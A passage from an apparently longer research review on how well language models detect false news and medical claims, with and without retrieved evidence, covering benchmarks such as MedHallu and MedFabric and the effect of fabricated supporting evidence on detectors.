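For a harder test, Chen and colleagues took 431 NBC News stories from the first two weeks of March 2024, after all five models' knowledge cutoffs, and had GPT-4o write a false version of each. Removing 29 invalid pairs left 402 true stories and 402 false ones on the same topics. The falsehoods were checkable, since people with access to Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 items correctly.

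The models rated each item using no outside sources, articles from an archive of 811,000 news stories, or Google results. The researchers removed NBC's own pages from both sources. The table gives the AUC on the first set of false stories.

| Model | No retrieval | News archive | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.693 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.570 | 0.761 | 0.841 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.826 |
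| GPT-4o | 0.585 | 0.824 | 0.931 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.605 | 0.813 | 0.933 |

Without retrieval, all five were close to guessing. In the score model with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.585 means true stories averaged only 0.3 standard deviations above false ones. GPT-4o's gap widened to about 1.3 standard deviations with the archive and 2.1 with Google. These conversions are rough because many of the actual scores bunch at the top of the scale. Falsehoods selected to look plausible to a detector lowered GPT-4o's AUC further, to 0.488 without retrieval, 0.649 with the archive and 0.861 with Google.

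An AUC of 0.488 is slightly worse than guessing, so plausibility had stopped carrying any information about truth. Extra reasoning couldn't make up for that. On these hardest stories, having GPT-4o reason before it gave a score left its AUC just below 0.5 without retrieval, but raised it from 0.847 to 0.862 with Google. (These scores averaged fewer ratings per story, so they differ a little from the main results.)

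Detection without evidence works much better on older material. On four earlier sets of machine-written false news, GPT-4o's AUC without retrieval was between 0.82 and 0.89. On LIAR, a standard collection of PolitiFact claims from 2017, it scored 0.775 without retrieval and 0.811 with Google, a gain of less than four points. On the first set of March 2024 stories, Google added almost 35 points. Some of the difference must come from what GPT-4o had learned about older events, so these comparisons don't isolate plausibility. They do suggest that a good score on old claims is weak evidence of how well a detector will handle current news.

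Current models have later cutoffs and probably use search results better, but without evidence they face the same difficulty with events after those cutoffs.

### True stories that seem unlikely

A detector that flags implausible claims will also flag some true ones. Without retrieval, GPT-4o gave the true NBC stories an average score of 7.8, but some scored as low as 3.3. The low-scoring stories included reports about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and the White House's response to a Sesame Street character's post on inflation. With retrieval, the average for true stories rose to 9.3, and more than half got the maximum score. Retrieval made GPT-4o more accurate, but it also raised the scores for false stories.

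These detectors can flag true stories as false. In a test for *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model that judged videos by their content alone labelled a genuine construction accident fake. Its reason was that the injury, a steel bar impaling someone, was "highly improbable". News outlets report accidents like this partly because they are improbable, so improbability is an unreliable sign of falsehood in news.

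Some models also mislabel real news as fake more often in some genres than in others. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on real entertainment stories and real hard news from the same collection, without letting them look anything up. DeepSeek-V3.2's false-positive rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for the entertainment stories, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. The collection dates from 2020 or earlier, so many of these stories may have been in all four models' training data, which makes the false positives a little more surprising.

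Lai also had a model rewrite the entertainment stories in the style of hard news while keeping their claims. This changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently, which suggests that wording was not the main cause. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that the models often treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify, or treated entertainment journalism as inherently less reliable. These reasons differ somewhat from finding a particular claim implausible, although they can lead to the same verdict.

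Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news cut its false positives by about half without detectably lowering its detection rate. The instruction seems to have helped DeepSeek tell true entertainment stories from false ones, since simply making it more lenient would probably have caused it to miss more fakes. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2, so it doesn't work for every model.

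### What judges give as their reasons

Scores alone don't show why a judge accepts a falsehood. The explanations that models write provide some evidence, but they don't reliably describe how a model reached its verdict.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, studied arguments people wrote in German and English. Participants argued for a statement they had been given and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the participant did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true. In the main test, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini all labelled most of the arguments truthful when given a simple instruction. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made them label more arguments deceptive, but accuracy stayed near chance, and larger models did little better.

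The researchers then analysed the reasons Mistral-7B gave for its wrong verdicts. These reasons were mostly about whether a text was factually accurate, even though the model's instructions were to put the author's intention first. Mistral often passed false statements if they seemed plausible or the author sounded confident.

For example, Mistral passed all four arguments about what camels store in their humps, although only two gave the correct answer, fat, and the other two gave water. One of the false arguments presented the fat explanation as a common misconception, and Mistral's reason for passing it was that the author was "correcting this misconception". Mistral described the other false argument as clear and accurate.

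Mistral was right to pass that last argument, because the question was about deception and the argument's author sincerely believed that humps hold water, but its explanation was wrong. The examples are still relevant to falsity, because Mistral endorsed two incompatible accounts of the same animal. It had evidently retained the correct account from training, or could at least recognise it, but it accepted whichever one the author presented. A judge may therefore pass a plausible falsehood even when it has the knowledge to reject it.

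This evidence comes from one small model, and the camel arguments illustrate the effect without measuring how often it occurs. The texts were also written to persuade, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the claim and how much from the confidence and supporting detail around it.

### Claims that get no verdict

In the score model, a detector must either flag a claim or pass it. A language model can also decline to answer, which is often sensible when it cannot check a plausible claim.

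*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write 92 news stories that contained errors. Some stories were impossible, such as Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers after his death. Some were unlikely, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and some described real events with a wrong date, place or participant. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims by hand and checked each one themselves.

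The table gives GPT-4o's results on the 697 claims from its own stories. The correct verdicts include a few that GPT-4o reached by faulty reasoning.

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

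Without search, GPT-4o caught only 39% of the false claims, but it accepted just 5% as true and gave no verdict on the rest. When it gave a verdict on a false claim, it was right 88% of the time without search and 85% with search. Search raised the detection rate mainly because GPT-4o gave verdicts more often, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 15%. Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts.

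Yao and colleagues did not break these figures down by plausibility, but they report that the models were very good at rejecting stories like the one about Bryant and quite uncertain about unlikely recent events. The two kinds of story differ in more than plausibility, though, because Bryant's death is very well documented. Familiarity clearly mattered, since without search GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a faulty reason or no verdict for 39% of claims from national stories and 80% of claims from local ones, which would include a wrong closing time for a town library.

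The search returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and got 64 of those right. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lack of results prompted it to guess that a claim was false. That guess would usually have been correct here, because 76% of the claims were false. In ordinary news it would produce many false alarms, especially about small events that nobody else had covered. The evidence-based model in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* made the same mistake, treating a lack of evidence for an event as evidence that it had not happened.

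### Falsehoods at four levels of plausibility

No published study appears to have had people rate the plausibility of false claims and then had a separate detector judge the same claims. If the detection rate were 71% for less plausible falsehoods and 55% for more plausible ones, as in the weaker example above, such a study would need only about 140 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

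*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* provides the closest substitute, a set of 540 fabricated claims. The paper defined four levels of plausibility before testing any models. Each claim places an invented thing in a larger group. For example, one adds a nonexistent seventh member to a real pop group. A claim at the third level concerns a 20,000-year-old electronic computer, and one at the fourth concerns the largest prime number, which cannot exist.

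The models could accept a claim, reject it or say they were uncertain. The researchers first asked them about each claim with no other information. They then placed copies of a model in groups of six and instructed one copy in each group to promote the claim. Over ten rounds, the copies exchanged messages and searched a simulated web that came to include articles supporting the claim. The last column of the table gives the average acceptance among the other five copies, for four Qwen3 models.

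| Level | Definition | Number of claims | Qwen3-8B acceptance, asked directly | Qwen3 acceptance after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | An ordinary addition that fits common expectations | 143 | 9.1% | 97.8% |
| Moderately plausible | An unusual but feasible change | 133 | 5.3% | 96.0% |
| Implausible | A sharp departure from expectations that breaks no firm rule | 129 | 1.6% | 83.9% |
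| Impossible | A violation of logic, physics or an institution's explicit rules | 135 | 0.0% | 82.4% |

The direct questions come closest to testing evidence-free detection, and acceptance rose with plausibility. But the percentages represent only 13, 7, 2 and 0 accepted claims, all accepted by the smallest of the four models. The published averages imply that the three larger models accepted only one claim between them. The researchers had also discarded candidate claims that an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, accepted without evidence. This probably removed some of the most convincing falsehoods and made the trend look weaker.

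After ten rounds, the models accepted fewer of the less plausible claims, but nearly all of the decline came between the moderately plausible and the implausible claims. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar drop, accepting 74.0% and 73.5% of claims at the two most plausible levels, 52.4% of implausible claims and 57.9% of impossible ones. The models seem to have distinguished ordinary claims from strange ones but responded little to how strange a claim was.

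Subject matter may account for some of the drop. Averaged over all levels, the Qwen3 models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics. The levels may well contain different mixtures of subjects, since an invented product is easy to make plausible and an invented mathematical object can easily be impossible. Acceptance after ten rounds also depended on the supporting articles and messages, so it doesn't measure how well a model judges a claim on its own.

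The study included models from 2026 but gives only their overall results. Asked directly, GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6% of the claims and Claude Opus 5 accepted 0.6%. After the group discussions, they accepted an average of 50.4% and 39.9%. The low initial figures don't show that current models can recognise almost any fabrication without evidence, because every claim in the set was false and an answer of "uncertain" counted as resistance. A model that was unsure about every unfamiliar name would do just as well. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed true claims about equally obscure products, musicians and theorems.

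## False answers that differ only slightly from the true one

A false statement can seem plausible because it is nearly true. Small errors might therefore be more believable than large ones and harder for detectors to catch. Most of the evidence comes from medical question-answering, and the findings depend a good deal on how researchers define "small".

### Small errors and human readers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared small and large errors. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions, one true, one with a minor falsehood and one with a major falsehood. For example, one true answer gave a colour as white, the minor version gave it as pale violet, and the major version gave it as neon green and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

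Each of the 419 participants rated six true answers, six minor falsehoods and six major ones from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). True answers averaged 3.99, minor falsehoods 3.21 and major ones 2.43, so the gap from true answers was twice as large for major falsehoods as for minor ones. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching a falsehood, participants caught 29% of the minor ones and 53% of the major ones. Random ratings would have caught 40% of both. A general warning about inaccurate answers raised the share caught from 25% to 32% for minor falsehoods and from 48% to 57% for major ones, without lowering the ratings of true answers.

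Minor falsehoods were clearly more believable than major ones, but the design made this very likely, because Nahar and colleagues had asked for minor falsehoods that readers would not spot instantly and major ones that they would notice. The major falsehoods were also more sensational, so the two kinds differed in more than their distance from the truth.

### MedHallu's three tiers

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test for detectors from 10,000 questions in PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions with answers. They gave the model Qwen2.5-14B each question, its true answer and the research text behind it. The model had to write a false answer close in meaning to the true one and within 10% of its length.

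Three other models then saw the true and false answers together, and each chose the one that seemed more accurate. The false answer was labelled "hard" if all three models chose it, "medium" if two did, and "easy" if one did. If none did, the system revised the false answer and tried again. If every attempt failed, the system kept the candidate most similar to the true answer and labelled it "easy".

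Detectors classified each answer as hallucinated or not, first without evidence and then with the research text as gold evidence. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| Model | Role in building the test | Easy | Medium | Hard | Easy, with text | Medium, with text | Hard, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o mini | Grader | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.761 |
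| Gemma-2-9B | Grader | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grader | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.923 | 0.832 | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Wrote the false answers | 0.773 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.935 | 0.856 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.880 | 0.796 | 0.722 |

Every model in the table did worse on each harder tier, partly because of how the tiers were built. The hard tier consists of answers that misled the three language models used as graders, so language models would be expected to do poorly on it. The graders' F1 fell by an average of 0.34 between the easy and hard tiers, but this drop is close to a repeat of their earlier mistakes. Among the seven general models that did no grading, including GPT-4o and several smaller ones, the average drop was 0.22.

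That smaller drop is better evidence that the hard answers have something in common. It could be closeness to the truth, plausibility, or a gap in medical knowledge that most models share. The tiers are based only on how many graders chose the false answer, so they don't show which of these it is.

Supplying the research text helped the models a lot with both easy and hard falsehoods, and it seems to have helped about equally with each. In both tiers, it closed between 50% and 60% of the distance to a perfect score. For the nine general models other than GPT-4o, the average gap between the tiers shrank from 0.26 to 0.15 because scores on the easy answers had less room to rise. GPT-4o mini's F1 and precision imply that its overall detection rate rose from 50% to 86%.

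Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 rose only modestly, from 0.74 to 0.80, even though the model gave a definite verdict on just 34% of the answers.

### Closeness in meaning

To test closeness directly, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers per question and grouped those that implied one another. Answers in the same group tended either to all mislead the models or to all fail, which suggests that content mattered more than wording. The researchers then compared each group with the true answer using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning by comparing the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. It equals 1 when the two representations point in the same direction.

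Groups that misled the models had an average similarity of 0.715 to the truth, against 0.696 for the others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but it is tiny. Word overlap showed a similar pattern (0.358 against 0.319). All the false answers came from a model that had been told to stay close to the truth, so a wider range of similarity might have shown a stronger relationship.

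The method of comparison may also have created some of the difference. A model given two answers with nearly the same meaning has to choose almost at random, so it will often pick the false one. A detector given one answer at a time doesn't have to choose between them. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence that false answers are harder to detect when they are close to the true one.

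### Incomplete answers and invented evidence

MedHallu sorts its false answers into four types, and a small Qwen model caught some types more often than others.

| Type of answer | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leaves out essential information | 54% |
| Gives the wrong biological mechanism | 68% |
| Misunderstands the question | 68.8% |
| Invents methods or evidence | 76.6% |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that subtle manipulation of real medical information is harder to detect than fabrication. But fabricated evidence makes up only 0.5% of the test, or about 50 answers, so its 76.6% detection rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Detection also ranged from 54% for psychiatry to 68% for drugs and chemicals, so it varied almost as much by medical topic as by type of false answer.

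A more basic problem with the comparison is that two of the paper's examples are true. Its example of an incomplete answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria", in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Its example of a misunderstood question is an accurate description of vitamin C that doesn't address whether the vitamin helps patients with sepsis. A detector that classifies either answer as true is correct. The example of invented evidence, by contrast, is a trial of "quantum-guided" knee surgery with gold-infused grafts and a 99.7% success rate.

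These are illustrations, and many of the actual test answers do contradict the research. But misunderstood questions make up 76% of the test, so some of the answers counted as missed falsehoods may be true but incomplete or irrelevant.

### Newer models on MedHallu

The models that Pandit and colleagues tested are now far behind the best ones, but newer models have not all done well on their questions. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) tested several on 353 pairs of true and false answers, with optional search tools. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GLM-5.2 was right 63.0% of the time, Qwen3.5-27B 58.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 55.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model trained specifically for medical checking reached 75.5%.

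The reported scores also show what kind of mistakes the models made. When half the answers are false, accuracy A and F1 together give the detection rate:

R = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

GLM-5.2 caught only about 31% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 5% of the true ones, for an F1 of 0.455. The specially trained model caught about 53% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 2% of the true ones. It searched on every item, whereas the ordinary models often answered without searching.

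The labels may partly explain the low detection rates. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* defines a hallucinated answer as one with a substantive error that affects its core conclusion. A model applying that definition should accept "Penicillin kills bacteria", which the test might count as a missed hallucination. The report doesn't separate the results by tier, so they don't show whether the hard answers are still harder for these models.

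*CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a medical safety system whose hallucination checker reached an AUC of 0.77 on 200 MedHallu samples. The paper reports that the checker was less sensitive to subtle or highly plausible errors, but gives no separate detection rates to support this.

By contrast, AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, an entry in a Stanford database, covers 13 models on 2,000 items and marks the test as saturated, which usually means the best models have little room left to improve. Differences in the models, instructions or evidence supplied could explain why this result looks so different from the 2026 scores above. MedHallu scores from different studies therefore appear hard to compare.

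### The writing-style shortcut

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) also object in *MEDFABRIC* that people wrote MedHallu's true answers and a language model wrote its false ones, so a detector can separate the two by style without checking any facts. In one pair, an online tool for detecting AI writing rated the false answer 72% AI-written and the true answer 3%.

Kwok and colleagues measured this shortcut by training simple classifiers that could not assess medical claims. One used features such as sentence length and punctuation and separated MedHallu's true and false answers with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another used the frequencies of words and word pairs and reached 88.1%.

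The shortcut is most serious for trained classifiers. Pandit and colleagues did not train their detectors on MedHallu, so those models could not have learned it. Style may still have affected which answers entered the hard tier. The false answer was always the machine-written one, so if the graders favored text that resembled their own, they would have tended to choose it. Nobody seems to have tested how much this affected the selection.

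### Falsehoods that differ by a word

To remove the shortcut, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite true answers from MedHallu in its own style and then make a false version of each by introducing a single factual error. The resulting test, MedFabric, has 646 pairs. Their median ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share, is 0.95 out of 1. The classifiers based on style and word frequency scored between 31% and 56% on these pairs. The scores far below 50% probably result from testing on near-duplicates, because a classifier that has learned that one answer is true will tend to label its almost identical partner true as well.

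Without gold evidence, no detector scored much above 0.60 in macro F1. GPT-4o scored 0.602 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.574. BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, scored 0.343, close to the 0.333 that a detector gets by giving every answer the same verdict.

Three annotators with biomedical training, whom the paper sometimes calls clinicians, also did poorly. They judged 120 pairs, each with a short passage of evidence, and their majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.533. The passages often lacked the fact needed to settle the question, so this score doesn't show how well the annotators would have done with the full documents. When the researchers consulted those documents for the disputed pairs, they confirmed factual errors in 85.8% of the sampled false answers. Most of the rest contained additions that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted.

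MedFabric therefore looks like strong evidence that small errors are hard to detect. But Kwok and colleagues also used a detector with access to evidence to check whether smaller changes were harder to catch than larger ones.

| Number of changed tokens | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2–3 | 66% |
| 4–10 | 70% |
| More than 10 | 60% |

The correlation between the size of the change and detection was 0.02 across 545 false answers (95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.10), so any linear relationship in this sample is weak. If anything, the detector did worst on the largest changes.

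MedFabric includes only false answers that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had preferred to the true ones. This filter can hide a real relationship between the size of a change and how hard it is to detect. Suppose a judge misses 60 of 100 small changes and 20 of 100 large ones, and only those 80 answers are kept. A second detector that makes the same mistakes will miss nearly all 80, whatever their size, even though small changes were three times as likely to be missed before filtering. The distortion is probably milder in MedFabric, because the detector had evidence that the judge apparently lacked, but it makes the near-zero correlation less conclusive.

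The filter may have made the test hard only for GPT-4o. To check this, Kwok and colleagues asked two Qwen models to pick the false answer in each pair, once in each order. The models were correct both times for 38% and 41% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing, and they tended to fail on the same pairs. This suggests that the test is also hard for models other than GPT-4o, although both models checked come from one family.

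### What the detector has to check

The kind of change mattered more than its size. The same detector caught 58.8% of changes that reversed a negation, 66.2% of those that replaced one medical term with another and 76.5% of those that altered a number. It caught 82.4% of changes in direction, such as "higher" to "lower", but there were only about 17 of these. Chance would not easily produce the difference between negations and numbers, but it could well explain the smaller difference between negations and medical terms, since there were only about 60 negations.

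One true answer linked a measure of shock to increased mortality in patients with head injuries, and the false version changed "with" to "without". Kwok and colleagues suggest that such changes are hard to catch because every medical term still matches the evidence. The detector has to work out what the passage means. A changed number is easier to catch, because the detector can check whether it appears in the passage.

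This explanation fits the weak effect of the size of the change. Changing "with" to "without" and changing "60" to "50" both alter a single word, but they require different checks. Closeness in wording is also a poor measure of closeness to the truth, because adding or removing a negation barely changes the text but can reverse the claim.

### Right, wrong and missing passages

Evidence affected detection much more than the size or kind of change did. Kwok and colleagues tested two models with the right passage, a passage found by a simple search, no passage, or a passage about something else. The table gives macro F1 on MedFabric.

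| Model | Right passage | Retrieved passage | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.602 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.574 | 0.350 |

The paper's summary contrasts 91% with the right passage and 35% with a wrong one, but these figures come from different models. Each model's score still fell by about half when it was given a wrong passage, from 0.913 to 0.472 for GPT-4o and from 0.711 to 0.350 for Qwen3-4B. Good evidence also isn't enough if a detector can't use it well. With the right passage, BioMistral scored only 0.402, and a small model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another scored 0.566.

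Kwok and colleagues say that performance with wrong passages fell below chance because the models trusted the passages and were misled. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, may instead have given nearly all the answers the same verdict, perhaps by flagging whatever the passage did not support. This simpler explanation may fit that model better, because an irrelevant passage contains no information about which answer in a pair is false, and the model's score of 0.350 is close to the score for a constant verdict. If so, the model failed to separate true answers from false ones but had no tendency to reverse them.

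Supplying wrong passages was an artificial test. On MedFabric's small collection of texts, the search ranked the right passage first 93% to 97% of the time, which is why using retrieved passages worked almost as well as supplying the right ones. Adding 997 other medical passages reduced this to between 87% and 91%. A search of the open web could be much less reliable, as the uneven results for news and political claims suggest.

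Withholding a verdict when the evidence looks irrelevant can limit the damage. Kwok and colleagues tried this on a set of items, half with the right passage and half with a wrong one. They scored how similar each passage's words were to the question's on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.37 for right passages and 0.03 for wrong ones.

The detector's macro F1 was 0.610 when it judged every item and 0.742 when it judged only the half with the most similar passages. In that half, 99% of the items had the right passage. On items with the wrong passage, its macro F1 was 0.334, again almost exactly what it would get by giving every item the same verdict.

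This check, which the paper calls a retrieval-confidence gate, worked so well partly because the wrong passages were about entirely different subjects. A passage from another study of the same drug could share most of the question's words without settling the claim. The gate also only identifies cases where the detector lacks the evidence to judge, so it doesn't make plausible falsehoods easier to recognise.

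### Subtle errors in summaries and answers

In RAGTruth, a dataset of model-written summaries and answers, human annotators marked passages that contradicted the source documents or were not supported by them, and classed these errors as evident or subtle. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) trained a small detector to find the errors. It hides each word of the output in turn, searches the source for a matching word, and flags the hidden word if it finds no good match.

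The detector caught 82.9% of subtle unsupported text and 75.8% of evident unsupported text, measured in characters. It caught a larger share of the subtle text in one task and of the evident text in the other, so these figures only appear to contradict the idea that subtle errors are harder to catch.

| Task | Evident unsupported text | Subtle unsupported text |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 87.6% | 91.2% |
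| Summarising news | 50.1% | 37.7% |
| Both tasks | 75.8% | 82.9% |

The detector did much better on answers than on summaries, and answers contained 84% of the subtle unsupported text, compared with 68% of the evident text. If the subtle text had been split between the tasks like the evident text, the detector would have caught 74.3% of it, nearly the same as its rate for evident text. The higher detection rate for subtle errors therefore comes from the mix of tasks. The results on summaries still suggest that subtle errors can be harder to find.

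The detector was far worse at catching text that contradicted the source. It caught 15.8% of evident contradictions and 18.3% of subtle ones. In one example, the source said a pharmacists' association opposed laws requiring or prohibiting its members' participation in executions, but the model's output said the association had urged laws prohibiting it. The detector found a close match between "urged" and "opposes", probably because the surrounding words were so similar, and missed the error.

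Yamada and Arase explain that contradictions usually have closely related text in the source, while unsupported additions often have none. Their detector treats similarity to the source as a sign of accuracy, so it is especially likely to miss errors that resemble the source. Detectors that compared numerical representations of whole answers had a similar problem on MedFabric, where they scored between 0.41 and 0.48.

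Other detectors handle small changes better. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether the source supports each part of a summary as it is being written. Its F1 for unsupported text was 0.781 on summaries with small, deliberate edits and 0.476 on naturally occurring errors from RAGTruth. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers balanced supported and unsupported examples in the first set, which raises F1. Still, the first score shows that a detector with the source document can catch many small changes.

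### Closeness and plausibility

False answers are much closer to the true ones in MedFabric (median ROUGE-L 0.95) than in MedHallu (0.23), which allows a rough comparison. If closeness alone made false answers hard to detect, detectors should do much worse on MedFabric.

Kwok and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B on both MedHallu and MedFabric. Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 0.643 on MedHallu and 0.602 on MedFabric, a difference smaller than the variation between its runs on MedHallu. Qwen3-4B scored 0.592 and 0.574. With the right passage, GPT-4o scored considerably higher on MedFabric's nearly identical answers (0.913) than on MedHallu (0.747), while Qwen3-4B scored somewhat lower on MedFabric (0.711) than on MedHallu (0.786).

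The tests differ in other ways, including MedHallu's doubtful labels and MedFabric's filter, so these figures can't isolate the effect of closeness, but they make a large general effect seem unlikely. Closeness is clearly a problem for detectors that rely on similarity. For a capable language-model judge with the right passage, a small change may even make the error easier to detect, because there is one specific mismatch to find.

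None of these tests had people rate how believable each false answer was, so they don't show whether plausibility, as distinct from similarity to the true answer, makes medical falsehoods harder to detect. In one MedFabric pair, the false answer replaces the immune-signalling protein TNF-α with another, IL-6, which Kwok and colleagues consider equally plausible in that context. A detector without evidence would have to know which protein the original study named. A longer false answer that named several equally plausible proteins could be just as hard to reject, even though it would differ more from the true answer.

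## False claims supplied with fabricated or repeated support

In the medical tests, researchers made false answers easier or harder to reject by changing the answers themselves. A false claim can also seem more plausible because of what accompanies it, such as an invented quotation from a librarian about closing times.

Fabricated or repeated support mainly affects detectors that use evidence, since a detector given only the claim never receives the support. Retrieval can help a detector only if the retrieved passages can change its verdict, so a fabricated passage may change the verdict too.

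How much a passage should change a detector's verdict depends on how much more often such passages accompany true claims than false ones. Suppose the detector starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the library closes at six. If a newspaper is four times as likely to report this closing time when it is true, one report raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. Reports from three newspapers that each checked independently raise the odds to 64 to 4, or 94%. If two of them copied the first, the chance should stay at 50%. If a forger could have produced the report just as easily for a false claim, the chance should stay at 20%.

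A detector can give support too much weight because it makes the claim seem more likely, as it might to a person who had not checked. The detector may also do this for reasons that have little to do with plausibility, such as instructions to rely on whatever text it receives or a tendency to treat matching words as proof. When one model received the wrong passages in MedFabric, it may simply have given nearly every answer the same verdict.

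### Fabricated support for obvious and subtle falsehoods

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much fabricated support changes models' verdicts. They had GPT-4.1 write three false claims from each of 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, including health, sports and politics. The easy claims contained obvious errors, the medium ones mixed accurate and invented details, and the hard ones stayed close to the article but altered its meaning. GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of support for each of the 4,800 claims, in a weak version and several more credible ones.

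Wan and colleagues had six models rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, testing one of the models both with and without reasoning. They counted a rating of 3 or less as judging the claim false. Every claim was false, so the table gives detection rates.

| Support supplied | GPT-5, easy | GPT-5, medium | GPT-5, hard | Qwen2.5-72B, hard | Llama3-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.9% | 90.1% |
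| Weak | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 86.1% | 92.6% |
| Credible, first version | 76.6% | 50.9% | 38.8% | 25.9% | 46.3% |
| Credible, third version | 63.0% | 35.9% | 25.6% | 16.8% | 35.0% |

When claims came without support, their difficulty made little difference to GPT-5's detection rate, which was 99.6% for easy claims and 95.3% for hard ones. With the first credible version of the support, the gap grew from 4 points to 38.

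Under the earlier model of scores and thresholds, support appears to have raised the scores of easy, medium and hard claims about equally, but many more hard claims crossed the threshold for acceptance because they started closer to it. This may explain why support seems to work especially well for subtle falsehoods. A detection rate of 99.6% puts the average easy claim 2.65 standard deviations below the threshold, and 95.3% puts the average hard claim 1.67 below it. The first credible version moved the easy claims up by 1.93 standard deviations, the medium ones by 1.94 and the hard ones by 1.96. For GPT-3.5, the shift was about 1.6 at every level. These conversions are rough because the ratings were whole numbers.

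If this explanation is right, testing detectors on claims presented without support can hide most of the effect of plausibility. GPT-5 caught nearly all the false claims of this kind, so its detection rate could differ only slightly between more and less plausible ones.

The weak support is a useful control. It slightly improved GPT-5's detection of hard claims, so the mere presence of supporting text cannot explain the collapse. (The credible version was nearly twice as long, at about 42 words to 23, but length made almost no difference when Palta and colleagues studied how arguments shift plausibility ratings.)

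Credible support also misled models about real misinformation. Wan and colleagues took 250 false claims from 16 existing datasets, all of which GPT-4.1 could identify as false. GPT-5 identified 96.0% of them as false when they had no support, 94.0% when they had weak support and 63.6% when they had the first version of credible support.

Qwen-turbo caught fewer false claims when it reasoned before answering. With the first credible version, it caught 43.4% of hard claims with reasoning and 69.5% without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to whether the evidence is coherent. They also conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B gave false claims higher ratings than Qwen2.5-32B did. That conclusion seems weaker, because the larger model already rated hard claims higher without support (2.56 against 1.90), and its ratings had risen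 less by the third credible version (1.29 points against 1.79).

The results don't show how much of the effect was due to plausibility. Models had to say whether they believed each claim "based on the provided evidence", so a model that accepted well-supported claims was partly following instructions. Two experts, without looking anything up, rated a sample of the support 3.79 out of 5 for credibility on average, but no people rated the claims with and without the support. The test also had no true claims, so it can't show whether support made the models worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to accept any claim.

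### Warnings about what the support is for

Wan and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model reads the support and writes a warning about how it might influence people. The detector then reads the warning before the support. They tried three models for writing the warnings. The table gives GPT-5's detection rates with the third credible version.

| Model writing the warnings | Easy | Medium | Hard |
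|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 35.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.6% | 51.3% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 60.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

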